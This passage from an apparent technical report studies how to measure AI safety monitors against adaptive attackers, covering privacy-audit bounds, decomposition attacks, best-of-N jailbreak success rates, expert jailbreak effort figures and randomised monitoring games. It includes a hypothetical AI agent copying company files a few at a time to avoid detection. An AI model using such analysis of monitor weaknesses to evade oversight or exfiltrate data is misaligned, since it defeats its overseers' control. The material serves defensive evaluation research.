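With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, no attacker can exceed a TPR of about 0.27% at an FPR of 0.1%, even with unlimited computation. With ε = 8, the same formula gives a cap of about 300%, which doesn't limit the attacker at all. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites CIFAR-10 results in which private training reached only 60% accuracy at ε ≈ 1 and needed ε ≈ 8 to exceed 80%. Training without privacy exceeds 99%.

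Some proofs limit the whole ROC curve. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of differential privacy in which telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means μ apart. For μ = 1, this limits the TPR to 9.2% at an FPR of 1%. The monitor in the running example has the same TPR against the adapted attacks, but that result is for one attack policy, whereas the privacy proof covers every possible attacker.

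An audit runs the inequality in reverse. If an attack achieves a given TPR and FPR, then

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

For a TPR of 10%, an FPR of 0.1% and δ = 0.00001, ε must be at least ln(99.99), or 4.6. An auditor has to allow for sampling error in both rates. Suppose the attack correctly identifies the record in 100 of 1,000 models trained with it, and wrongly reports it in one of 1,000 trained without it. The measured rates are the same as above, but Clopper-Pearson limits put the TPR above 8.2% and the FPR below 0.56%, so the auditor can claim with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 2.7.

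An audit's lower bound on ε should never exceed the upper bound from a proof. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) reports a case where it did. The developers of a training method claimed ε = 0.21 for their software. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models with a mislabelled image and 100,000 without it, and their attack for telling the two groups apart had a TPR of 4.922% and an FPR of 0.174%. After allowing for sampling error, they concluded that ε was above 2.79. The software had divided by the number of images in a training batch one time too many, so it added far too little noise. A guarantee for a monitor could fail in the same way, because a proof about an algorithm does not cover mistakes in the code.

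In the standard private training method, DP-SGD, the trainer limits how much each record can affect an update and adds random noise. Audits of this method have come close to the proved limits. Nasr and colleagues did so on ordinary datasets with only two training runs, where earlier audits had needed thousands. They knew the noise followed a normal distribution, so they could infer the probability of rare outcomes from common ones. For the closest match, they assumed an attacker who sees every update during training and can insert an update of their own.

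According to Modi and colleagues, audits can now establish a value of ε within about 30% of the proved limit under a range of assumptions, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. They then added a filter that removes unusual records during training, and showed that the original privacy proof still holds. When the attacker could only insert a record and examine the final model, audits of the filtered method often gave an ε close to zero. The filter still lowered the measured leakage when the researchers designed records specifically to defeat it.

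Modi and colleagues give two possible explanations. The filtered method may be more private than its proof shows, or the audits may be too weak to find the leak. Until someone settles this, a cautious user should rely on the proved limit.

Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, proved that collecting more outputs cannot always remove this uncertainty. Without assumptions about the algorithm, an auditor who rarely rejects private algorithms must accept some badly leaking ones almost as often as private ones. For example, an algorithm could use a secret pattern in the last digits of its output to encode whether a record was present. Someone who knew the pattern could read it every time, but an auditor would see only random digits. Shi and Ma could limit both errors for most of the curve by assuming that higher outputs are always stronger evidence for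 the same conclusion about whether the record was present.

Privacy researchers can prove useful upper bounds because whoever trains the model adds the noise and knows its distribution, and because the change they must account for is precisely defined as a change to any one record. A monitor's operator controls neither the attacker's randomness nor how much of the input the attacker rewrites.

### Attacks that resemble ordinary use

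Some limits apply to every monitor, however well designed. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The monitor flags the case" is one such event. Its probability is the TPR under the attack distribution and the FPR under the benign one, so

TPR − FPR ≤ TV.

If the TV between attacks and benign cases is 0.1, no monitor can have a TPR above 11% at an FPR of 1%. The inequality also limits the AUROC. The highest possible ROC curve starts at a TPR of TV and rises in a straight line until it reaches 100% at an FPR of 1 − TV. The triangle above that line has an area of (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting it from 1 gives

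AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

When the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is 0.1, the highest possible AUROC for telling them apart is 0.595. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved this limit while studying the detection of AI-generated text, but it applies to any two distributions. The paper also showed that some pairs of distributions reach the limit exactly.

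For other pairs, the limit can be far above what a monitor achieves. In the running example, the TV between the benign scores and the adapted attack scores is 0.38, which would allow a TPR of up to 39% at an FPR of 1%, but the actual TPR is 9.2%. The inputs may differ more than their scores do, so a better monitor might exceed 39%.

An operator can rarely calculate the limit for real traffic, because estimating the TV between text distributions from samples is extremely difficult. A working monitor gives a lower bound, because the TV must be at least the monitor's TPR minus its FPR. The attacker's goal also restricts how small the TV can get. Attacks can match ordinary use only if ordinary users send the same inputs for harmless reasons, as when a software engineer and a thief ask the same question about a security flaw.

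Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a small total variation distance (TV) makes detection hard only for a single sample. As a detector sees more independent samples from the same source, the TV between the two possible collections, human-written and machine-written, approaches 1. Their example is a social media account that posts either human-written or machine-written text.

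Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a single message has a TV of 0.1, which puts the two means 0.25 apart. At an FPR of 1%, the best test on one message has a TPR of 1.9%. The TPR rises to 57% with 100 independent messages and 99.7% with 400. Combining messages helps an operator who can link a long series from a persistent attacker. It helps much less if the attacker needs only one message, spreads the work over several accounts or sends mostly ordinary requests.

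### Defining the set of attacks in language

The image guarantees cover all alterations up to a stated size. A similar proof for text could cover every version of a request in which each word is replaced by one from a list of synonyms. A ten-word request with five choices for each word has about 9.8 million versions, and a developer could run a fast monitor on all of them. A 20-word request has about 95 trillion, so the developer would need a method like interval bounds. The guarantee would not cover an attacker who rewrites the sentence, translates it or asks for the same help in a different form.

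A developer could instead define the set by meaning, as all requests that would lead to a certain harm. This is the set the operator cares about, but deciding whether a request belongs to it is the monitor's own task. A proof would need a separate, reliable definition of harm, and the automated judges described earlier are too inaccurate to provide one.

Huber's limit on the share of corrupted attacks avoids this difficulty because it needs no measure of distance between texts. The 67% floor above would apply equally to a text monitor. The floor's weak point is the assumption that 90% of attackers will keep behaving as before.

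La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, analyse attacks that split a harmful task into several individually harmless requests. Their model takes as given which complete conversations are harmful. They prove that a defender who sees only a fixed number of recent requests cannot, in general, prevent all harm and still be useful, because the information that makes the current request dangerous may have appeared before those requests.

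Their solution is a "watchman", a running memory that classifies each point in a conversation as safe or unsafe to answer. Suppose that refusing is always safe and that, for any conversation the attacker could produce, the watchman has at most a probability m of mistaking an unsafe point for a safe one. Over N turns,

probability of harm ≤ N × m.

Harm requires at least one such mistake, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. If m is 0.1%, the probability of harm in a 50-turn conversation is at most 5%.

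This formula needs a worst-case miss rate, but developers usually have only an average over test conversations. La Malfa and colleagues point out that attackers can target a case the monitor rarely misses. If a deterministic monitor misses one in 1,000 unsafe points in a test, its average miss rate is 0.1%, but its worst-case miss rate is 100% because it misses that point every time, so the formula gives no guarantee.

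Perfect classification can require a very large number of checks. If a monitor stores N pieces of a conversation and can only test whether a given combination is harmful, it may have to check all 2ᴺ combinations, or about a billion for 30 pieces. If adding more pieces never makes a harmful combination harmless, one check of all the pieces together is enough. Even a monitor that developers can easily train from labelled examples may be hard to certify, because the examples may not include the one unsafe conversation it misses.

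## How do the numbers change when the attacker can try many times?

A monitor that catches 75% of attacks lets one attempt in four through, so an attacker who can keep trying will usually succeed eventually. The success rate of a campaign, meaning all the attempts one attacker makes towards one goal, can be far higher than the success rate of a single attempt. How much higher depends largely on what happens after the monitor flags an attempt.

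In the running example, the threshold of 2.33 gives a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 1%. Suppose that the attacker needs only one success, that every unflagged attempt succeeds, and that the monitor's errors are independent. The table compares three responses to a flag.

| Response to a flag | Attacker succeeds within ten attempts | Ordinary users who lose their account within 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
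| Block the message | 94% | 0% |
| Block it, and close the account at the third flag | 58% | 8% |
| Close the account at the first flag | 25% | 63% |

The monitor and its ROC curve are the same in every row. Closing accounts helps only if they are hard to replace, since an attacker with ten accounts gets at least ten attempts even under the strictest rule.

### Success within N attempts

The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches at least once within N attempts. Measuring it directly takes a lot of compute when N is large. For example, 1,000 attempts at each of 159 goals come to 159,000 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates ASR@N from a much smaller test with a model called SABER.

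The average success rate alone is not enough for such an estimate, because goals differ in difficulty. The easy ones fall within a few attempts and the hard ones remain. SABER assumes that the chance of success per attempt, θ, varies across goals according to a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. An attacker fails N independent attempts at a goal with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

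ASR@N ≈ 1 − (Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. For a single attempt, the exact rate is α/(α + β).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, ASR@1 is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. For 1,000 attempts, the ratio of gamma functions is 1.69 and 1,000^(−0.4) is 0.063. Their product is the share of goals the attacker still hasn't achieved, about 11%, so ASR@1000 is about 89%. The table compares this with a case where every goal has the same 9.1% chance of success per attempt. For small N, the table uses a correction from Feng and colleagues that replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2.

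| Attempts per goal | Every goal equally hard | Beta(0.4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Once N is large, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of unreached goals by 10^(−α), or about 0.4 in this example. A larger α therefore means that the share of goals reached grows faster. Feng and colleagues say the opposite at one point, but their formula contradicts this. In this example, the attacker reaches half of the goals within 18 attempts but needs about 6,600 to reach 95%. When α is 1 or less, a few almost impossible goals make the average number of attempts per goal infinite, so the median is a better summary.

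Feng and colleagues tested three automated attacks on two language models with 159 harmful requests, using two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes each request's true success rate equals the observed one, was off by 12.04 points. It tends to underestimate the risk because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER's largest error was about six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

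The ranking of attacks can change as N grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, a simple randomised attack had a lower ASR@1 than an attack written by a specially trained model, but it was ahead by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the trained model's attack. This can happen when, in a hypothetical example, one attack has a 50% chance per attempt on a fifth of the goals and no chance on the rest, so its success rate starts at 10% and never exceeds 20%. Another attack with a 5% chance per attempt on every goal starts at 5%, overtakes the first at the fifth attempt and reaches 54% by the 15th. An evaluator who compared the attacks on a single attempt would choose the wrong one to represent the worst a persistent attacker could do.

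### Forecasting rare failures

SABER extrapolates to more attempts at the same goals, while *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates to more queries, because a model in public use receives far more queries than any test contains. A query that almost always gets a refusal may still produce a harmful answer once in many thousands of tries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

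Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, p, for each query in a small test and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest p among, for example, 90,000 queries.

The tests on dangerous chemicals and biological substances mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers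 false confidence. Because the forecasts are fitted to only ten points, they are also sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

Both methods assume that later attempts come from the same source as the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues studied only adversaries who do not adapt, and they note that real ones may change their queries in response to the model. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted α and β apply only to one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge. An attacker who has failed 100 times may switch methods, and the new method may succeed more often than the forecast for the old one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, for example, a forecast of 75% would have been accurate for the trained attack but too low for an attacker who switched to the randomised one.

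Extrapolation can also overstate the risk, because the operator may close accounts or fix the weakness before the attacker makes the thousandth attempt. The Beta model also implies that ASR@N approaches 100% for every attack as N grows, so it cannot represent goals that an attack will never reach.

### When one detection ends the campaign

Some attackers need many successes in a row and cannot afford to be caught. An AI agent that copies a company's files a few at a time, for example, may lose everything if the company detects it before the stolen data are of any use. Collins (2009), in *Payoff Based IDS Evaluation*, proposes judging intrusion detection systems by how much such an attacker can gain. He divides an attack into rounds of fixed length. In each round the attacker gains P and the defender detects the attack with probability D. If detection wipes out all gains, the expected payoff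 from k rounds is

k · P · (1 − D)ᵏ.

More rounds increase the attacker's possible gain but reduce the chance of keeping it. At D = 0.2, the attacker does best with four or five rounds, for an expected payoff of about 1.6P. At D = 0.1, the best choice is nine or ten rounds, for an expected payoff of about 3.5P. Halving the detection rate therefore slightly more than doubles the attacker's expected payoff.

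The result is different when the attacker keeps earlier gains. Someone who has already received harmful instructions still has them after the operator closes the account. Such an attacker has no reason to stop early, and the expected total is

P · (1 + (1 − D) + (1 − D)² + …) = P/D.

This total includes the gain from the round when the attacker is detected, because Collins assumes the defender reacts only at the end of a round. A monitor that blocks the flagged answer in time reduces the total by P. (The formula printed in the paper multiplies the sum by k, apparently by mistake.) The table also includes the two detection rates from the running example at a threshold of 2.33.

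| Detection rate per round | Best payoff if detection costs everything | Payoff if the attacker keeps earlier gains |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (known attacks) | 0.25P | 1.3P |
| 20% | 1.6P | 5P |
| 10% | 3.5P | 10P |
| 9.2% (adapted attacks, mean 1) | 3.8P | 10.9P |

When attackers adapt, the detection rate falls to about an eighth of its old value, and the best payoff for an attacker who loses everything if caught grows about fifteenfold. The payoff grows this much partly because an attacker facing a 75% detection rate can do no better than stop after one round.

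Collins also gives each attacker a target, such as the size of the file to steal. If an attacker needs 20 rounds and any detection ruins the attack, a monitor with a 20% detection rate per round leaves the attacker a 1.2% chance of success. A monitor that looks weak on single actions can therefore be adequate against a long task, if someone acts on a detection before the task ends.

The detection rate per round depends on how many false alarms the staff can handle. Collins allows one per eight-hour shift. With one-minute rounds there are 480 decisions in a shift, so the false positive rate can be at most about 0.2%. Ten-minute rounds would allow a false positive rate of about 2%, and so a higher detection rate, but would give the attacker more time before anyone reacts. Collins describes his results as qualitative, suitable for comparing defences but not for predicting actual losses.

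### When misses are correlated

The formula (1 − D)ᵏ assumes that detection in each round is independent of the other rounds. Suppose instead that a monitor always catches one attack method in five and never catches the other four. Its average detection rate is 20%, but an attacker who picks a method at random and keeps using it has an 80% chance of never being caught. After ten rounds the attacker's expected payoff is 8P, compared with 1.1P if the rounds were independent, and it grows with each additional round.

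Correlation has the opposite effect on an attacker who needs only one success. If the monitor catches every version of 75% of attacks and misses every version of the rest, the chance that at least one of ten versions of the same attack succeeds is 25%, not the 94% in the opening table. A developer can't tell whether an average detection rate makes the risk look too high or too low without knowing how many successes the attacker needs.

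Evaluators can measure the correlation by running each attack several times, with small variations, and checking whether the misses fall on the same attacks. They should then calculate each attack's chance of escaping detection for k rounds and average the results. If detection rates vary between attacks, this average is higher than (1 − D)ᵏ for two or more rounds, where D is the average detection rate.

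### Effort to a first success

If an attacker has unlimited attempts, ASR@N may approach 100% for every system, and then it no longer distinguishes good defences from bad ones. Effort metrics measure the hours, queries or money an attacker uses before the first success. For chemical and biological weapons, researchers usually count only a universal jailbreak as a success, meaning a method that works on most harmful questions in a field, because an amateur would need help with many steps.

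The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) therefore compares systems by how long experts take to jailbreak them. For two systems released six months apart, experts needed 10 minutes to get answers to biological misuse requests from the first and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, from the second. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

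The effort an attacker needs also varies by type of request, even within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests on the same model. A developer who published only the five-hour figure would describe only the best-defended part of the system.

Anthropic has published the most detailed effort figures, starting with those for a prototype described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. About 183 active participants attacked it for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), with rewards of up to $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The estimate relies on participants' own reports of their time, which may be too high. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on the company's chat service, which is more than any operator would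 accept.

Anthropic estimates that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on a public demonstration in February 2025. No one succeeded in the first five days, however, and then four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Two features of the demonstration made the attack easier than it would be in practice. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in normal operation it could investigate users who set them off repeatedly.

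For later systems, Cunningham and colleagues report how many high-risk vulnerabilities people found per thousand queries. An attack counts if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| System | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
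| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The refusal rates make this a much fairer comparison than hours alone, but the counts are small. If the oldest and newest systems were equally hard to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that the newest had one or none of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both. The tests also differed in their questions, rewards and guarded models.

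Systems can rank differently when measured by hours instead of queries. The production system has the lowest rate per query, but its one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, less than the average discovery time for the system with one classifier for the whole exchange. Discovery times also leave out everyone who failed. Participants spent 1,736 hours in total on the production system. That total is a better guide to how long a crowd of attackers would take, while the 30 hours is a better guide to how long one skilled person might need. Reports should give both, and should record the discovery time for each unsuccessful campaign as at least the length of the campaign.

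Results also depend on who the attackers are. Nobody in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got the system with two classifiers in sequence to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures the attacker's effort in money. In July 2026 the team ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks against each of several models and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower limit on the cost for those models. That limit applies only to this search method, and a different one could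 be much cheaper. Even with none found in 1,000 attempts, up to 0.3% of such random attacks could be universal.

The attacker's skill made a large difference against the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. Of the random attacks, 6.3% were universal against Grok and 1.8% against Gemini. For 500 attacks put together by an experienced red-teamer, those rates were 77% and 46%. The dollar figures are therefore probably too high for an attacker with that experience. They may also be too high because the automated judge missed 23.6% of real successes when checked against human labels. All the attacks were static, so the figures don't cover attackers who adapt an attack to the model's replies.

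### How effort figures age

The effort measured in a test depends on the tools and knowledge the attackers had at the time. AISI's experts needed only 10 minutes for the weaker of their two systems because they could use a vulnerability that was already public. Finding a new weakness may take weeks, but anyone who learns of it can reuse it with almost no effort until the operator fixes it. The hours to a first success therefore measure protection against the first attacker. How many others can follow depends on how long the operator takes to notice the weakness and fix it.

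Attackers can also pool their effort. A hundred people working eight hours a day would need just over two days to put in the 1,736 hours spent on Anthropic's production system. Whether that is a realistic threat depends on how many people want what the system protects and whether they share what they learn.

Automation lets attackers make more attempts per hour of expert time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using a program to send thousands of automated questions to a model until it complied. The team also got past the safeguards against hacking requests on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does most of the searching, an attack can take far fewer expert hours but more queries.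 The scarcity of experts then no longer protects an operator, though detecting and limiting unusual volumes of queries may still work well.

A measurement of attacker effort therefore needs a date, and developers should repeat it when better attack tools appear, even if the monitor has not changed. Reporting hours, queries and money together makes old figures easier to update. For example, if the price of running an attack program halves, an operator can recalculate the cost of an attack from the number of queries, but not from a statement that the system withstood 1,000 hours of testing.

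## Can the value of a game between attacker and monitor serve as the metric?

A game value is the payoff the defender can guarantee when both sides choose their best strategies. If an operator has one monitor with a fixed threshold, and the payoff is the true positive rate, the game value is the worst-case detection rate, because the attacker picks the attack that the monitor catches least often. The game value adds information beyond that rate when the operator has several monitors or thresholds and can hide which one is in use.

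### Two monitors and two attack types

Suppose an operator has two monitors, each with an FPR of 1%, and an attacker can reach the same goal with either of two attack types. The table gives the detection rates.

| Monitor | Type 1 | Type 2 | Even mix of types | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 55% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| A with probability 5/12, otherwise B | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

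Monitors A and B catch the same share of attacks when the attack types are evenly mixed. But an attacker who knows which monitor is running will use the type it catches less often, so the operator can count on catching only 20% of attacks with A or 30% with B.

The operator can do better by choosing a monitor at random for each case. If the probability of choosing A is q, the detection rates are

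type 1: 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

type 2: 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q.

Raising q helps against type 1 and hurts against type 2, so the lower of the two rates is highest when they are equal. This happens at q = 5/12, where both are 55%. The FPR stays at 1% because both monitors have that rate.

The attacker can hold the detection rate to 55%, whatever the operator does, by using each type half of the time. The operator can also guarantee a rate of at least 55%, so the game value is 55%.

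This is a zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. A mixed strategy is a random choice between options. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) defines a Nash equilibrium as a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The two mixed strategies here form a Nash equilibrium. No pair of fixed choices does, because the attacker would answer A with type 2, the operator would answer type 2 with B, the attacker would answer B with type 1, and the operator would go back to A.

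In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. This model often fits security better because attackers can study a system after its release. In a zero-sum game like this one, the operator loses nothing by publishing the probability of 5/12, as long as the attacker cannot see which monitor will check the next case. If the attacker can see which one will, the guarantee falls back to 30%.

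The operator could also run both monitors on every case. If their errors are independent, flagging every case that either monitor flags would catch 93% of type 1 and 84% of type 2, at an FPR of about 2%. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) calculated in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that adding a second independent detector can nearly halve the expected cost of errors, even when the second is worse than the first at every threshold. Choosing a monitor at random is therefore most useful when running every monitor costs too much or would raise too many false alarms.

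### Why a random choice can help

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example in which randomness reduces errors. Half of the cases belong to one class and lie at 0 on a line, and the rest belong to a second class and are split equally between −1 and 1. One classifier recognises the second class only on the left, and the other only on the right. Each misclassifies a quarter of the original cases, but an attacker who can move every point by up to 1 can make either one wrong every time. If the defender chooses between them by coin toss, the error rate under attack falls to three quarters, because no single move of a point at 0 makes both classifiers wrong.

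Random thresholds can do the same for a monitor. In the running example, the threshold of 2.33 has an FPR of 1% but misses every attack that scores 1.0, while a threshold of 1.0 catches them all at an FPR of 16%. If the operator applies the lower threshold to a random 6.3% of cases and flags nothing else, the average FPR is still 1% and the monitor catches 6.3% of attacks that score 1.0 or more.

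The random rule that provides this guarantee catches only about 6% of known attacks, compared with 75% at the fixed threshold. An operator would choose it only if they expected nearly all attackers to find the attack that scores 1.0.

### Games with a fixed false positive rate

La Malfa and colleagues show that a game between an attacker and a language model has a value whenever the numbers of turns and possible messages are finite. But if the payoff counts only harm, the model can achieve a perfect value by refusing every request, which would make it useless. They avoid this by requiring zero harmful conversations, then maximising worst-case helpfulness to ordinary users among the strategies that achieve this.

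Neyman-Pearson games deal with the problem by limiting the FPR. They are named after a statistical method that finds the test with the highest TPR for a given FPR. In the version by Tondi and colleagues, the attacker can distort both harmful and harmless data by a limited amount. The defender may use only rules whose FPR stays under a cap even when the attacker tries to cause false alarms, and the payoff is the miss rate.

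Tondi and colleagues found that, for long sequences of data, one attack is best whatever the defender does. An attacker therefore doesn't have to guess the defender's strategy or know how the original data were distributed. The proof covers detectors that use only how often each symbol appears in a sequence, whereas most monitors for language models use much more information.

Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, add a price for distortion. The attacker wants a low detection rate but pays λ for each unit of difference between the distorted attacks and the original ones. A "passive" detector keeps using the rule that was best for the original attacks. If its TPR was D, the attacker's best response reduces it to

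D e^(−1/λ) / (D e^(−1/λ) + 1 − D).

The FPR does not change, because this attacker has no reason to alter harmless messages. For the running example at a threshold of 2.33, the formula gives:

| Price of distortion, λ | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| No distortion (infinite price) | 75% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 2% |
| 0 | 0% |

Repeating the calculation at every threshold produces what Hu and colleagues call an equilibrium ROC curve. The attacker responds to each threshold on this curve, while an ordinary ROC curve uses the same attacks at every point. An evaluator would need to know λ to draw the curve for a real monitor. Cunningham and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy in jailbroken models, which shows that evasion has a disadvantage for the attacker, but they did not measure it in the units of λ.

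Hu and colleagues also study a "proactive" detector, whose rule is adjusted for expected distortion. It does better than the passive detector but worse than a detector that faces no attacker. It limits false alarms differently, flagging a message only when the probability that the sender is harmless is low enough. If attackers can distort messages without penalty and attacks are rare, even the proactive detector flags nothing.

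### Is the evaluation itself robust?

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, apply game theory to the evaluation instead of the detector. They want to know how far an operator can trust that a detector will do as well in use as it did in the test. Their metric is the expected cost per case. With a base rate of p,

expected cost = (1 − p) × FPR × cost of a false alarm + p × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss.

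An evaluation that promises a cost of at most r is robust if the real cost stays within r when an intruder changes the conditions within stated limits. The intruder stands for all attackers together and knows the ROC curve, the chosen threshold and the costs. It can do three things:

- change the base rate within a given range, by attacking more or less often
- make a share β of attacks undetectable, which lowers the TPR to (1 − β) × TPR
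- turn a share γ of harmless cases into false alarms, which raises the FPR to γ + (1 − γ) × FPR.

Suppose a miss in the running example costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, and the base rate is 1%. At a threshold of 2.33, the expected cost per case is 0.26 times the cost of a false alarm. If the intruder can double the base rate, with β at 10% and γ at 0.1%, the expected cost rises to 0.66. An evaluator who wants a robust result would report 0.66 as the worst-case cost, or look for a threshold with a lower one.

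The worst-case intruder depends on the metric. An intruder usually raises expected cost the most by attacking as often as the limits allow, but lowers precision the most by attacking as rarely as they allow, because a larger share of the alarms is then false.

Cárdenas and colleagues illustrate the game with a wireless network whose devices pass on each other's messages. A "watchdog" listens to check that a neighbour has forwarded a message. It catches 75% of dropped messages but raises a false alarm on 50% of forwarded ones. During a trial of the system, selfish devices can drop any share of messages, and they try to cause as many errors as possible so that the operator abandons the watchdog.

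If the operator always trusts the watchdog, the devices can forward every message and produce an error rate of 50%. If the operator always ignores it, the devices can drop every message and produce an error rate of 100%. The operator's best strategy is to trust the watchdog with probability 80% and otherwise assume that the message went through. The FPR and the miss rate are then both 40%, so the error rate is 40% however many messages the devices drop. If the devices drop 40% of messages, no strategy gives the operator a lower error rate.

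Cárdenas and colleagues also tested their method on log files from the 1998 DARPA evaluation. Their simple detector flagged any program run with unusually long input, a possible sign of an attack that overfills the program's memory. They chose a threshold using two weeks of data, which contained 13 attacks among 81,108 program runs, and applied it to three other weeks. They weighted a miss at 850 and a false alarm at 100.

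| Evaluation | Threshold | Promised cost per run | Cost in the other weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 399 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| Robust | 773 | 0.052 | 0.027 |

Under the standard evaluation, the best threshold was the one that had caught all 13 attacks. In the other weeks, that threshold's cost was more than twice what the evaluation had predicted, even though attacks were less common. The robust evaluation assumed that 10% of attacks would become undetectable and that one harmless run in 10,000 would cause an extra false alarm. Under those assumptions, the best threshold was one that had caught only ten of the attacks but had raised no false alarms. Its cost in the other weeks was no higher than predicted.

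This is encouraging but weak evidence. The other weeks came from the same dataset, so no attacker was responding to the detector, and 13 attacks are very few. The two thresholds were also nearly tied, with a worst-case cost of 0.0519 at 773 and 0.0520 at 399 on Cárdenas and colleagues' figures. If they had assumed that 9% of attacks would become undetectable instead of 10%, their method would have selected 399, the threshold that did badly.

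### Random thresholds on the attacker's reward

The games discussed so far treat every successful attack as equally valuable. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) let the attacker choose between small attacks and larger ones that are easier to notice. The early spam-filter model of Dalvi and colleagues had a similar trade-off, but each side could adapt only once. In the 2016 game, both sides keep adapting until neither can gain by changing strategy.

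In a game that Dritsoula and colleagues analyze, the attacker keeps the reward from an attack even if the defender detects it, but is penalized when detected. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also incurs a penalty for false alarms. Although the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the game has the same equilibria as a certain zero-sum game, so it can be solved with linear programming.

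Suppose that attackers can copy one, two or three files. They gain 1 per file and lose 5 if they are detected. There are ten ordinary users for every attacker, and 90% of these users copy one file, 8% copy two and 2% copy three. The defender loses 2.5 for each false alarm.

| Defender's rule | Attacker's best choice | Attacker's payoff | FPR | Defender's loss per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | Three files | 3 | 0% | 3 |
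| Flag three files | Two files | 2 | 2% | 2.5 |
| Flag two or more | One file | 1 | 10% | 3.5 |
| Random threshold | Any of them | 1 | 2.4% | 1.6 |

In the last row, the defender flags copies of two or more files 20% of the time, flags only copies of three files another 20%, and otherwise flags nothing. An attacker who copies two files is caught 20% of the time, and one who copies three is caught 40% of the time. The expected payoff is 1 for every choice, since 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1 and 3 − 5 × 0.4 = 1. The random threshold limits attackers to the same payoff as the strictest fixed rule in the table, with about a quarter of its false alarms.

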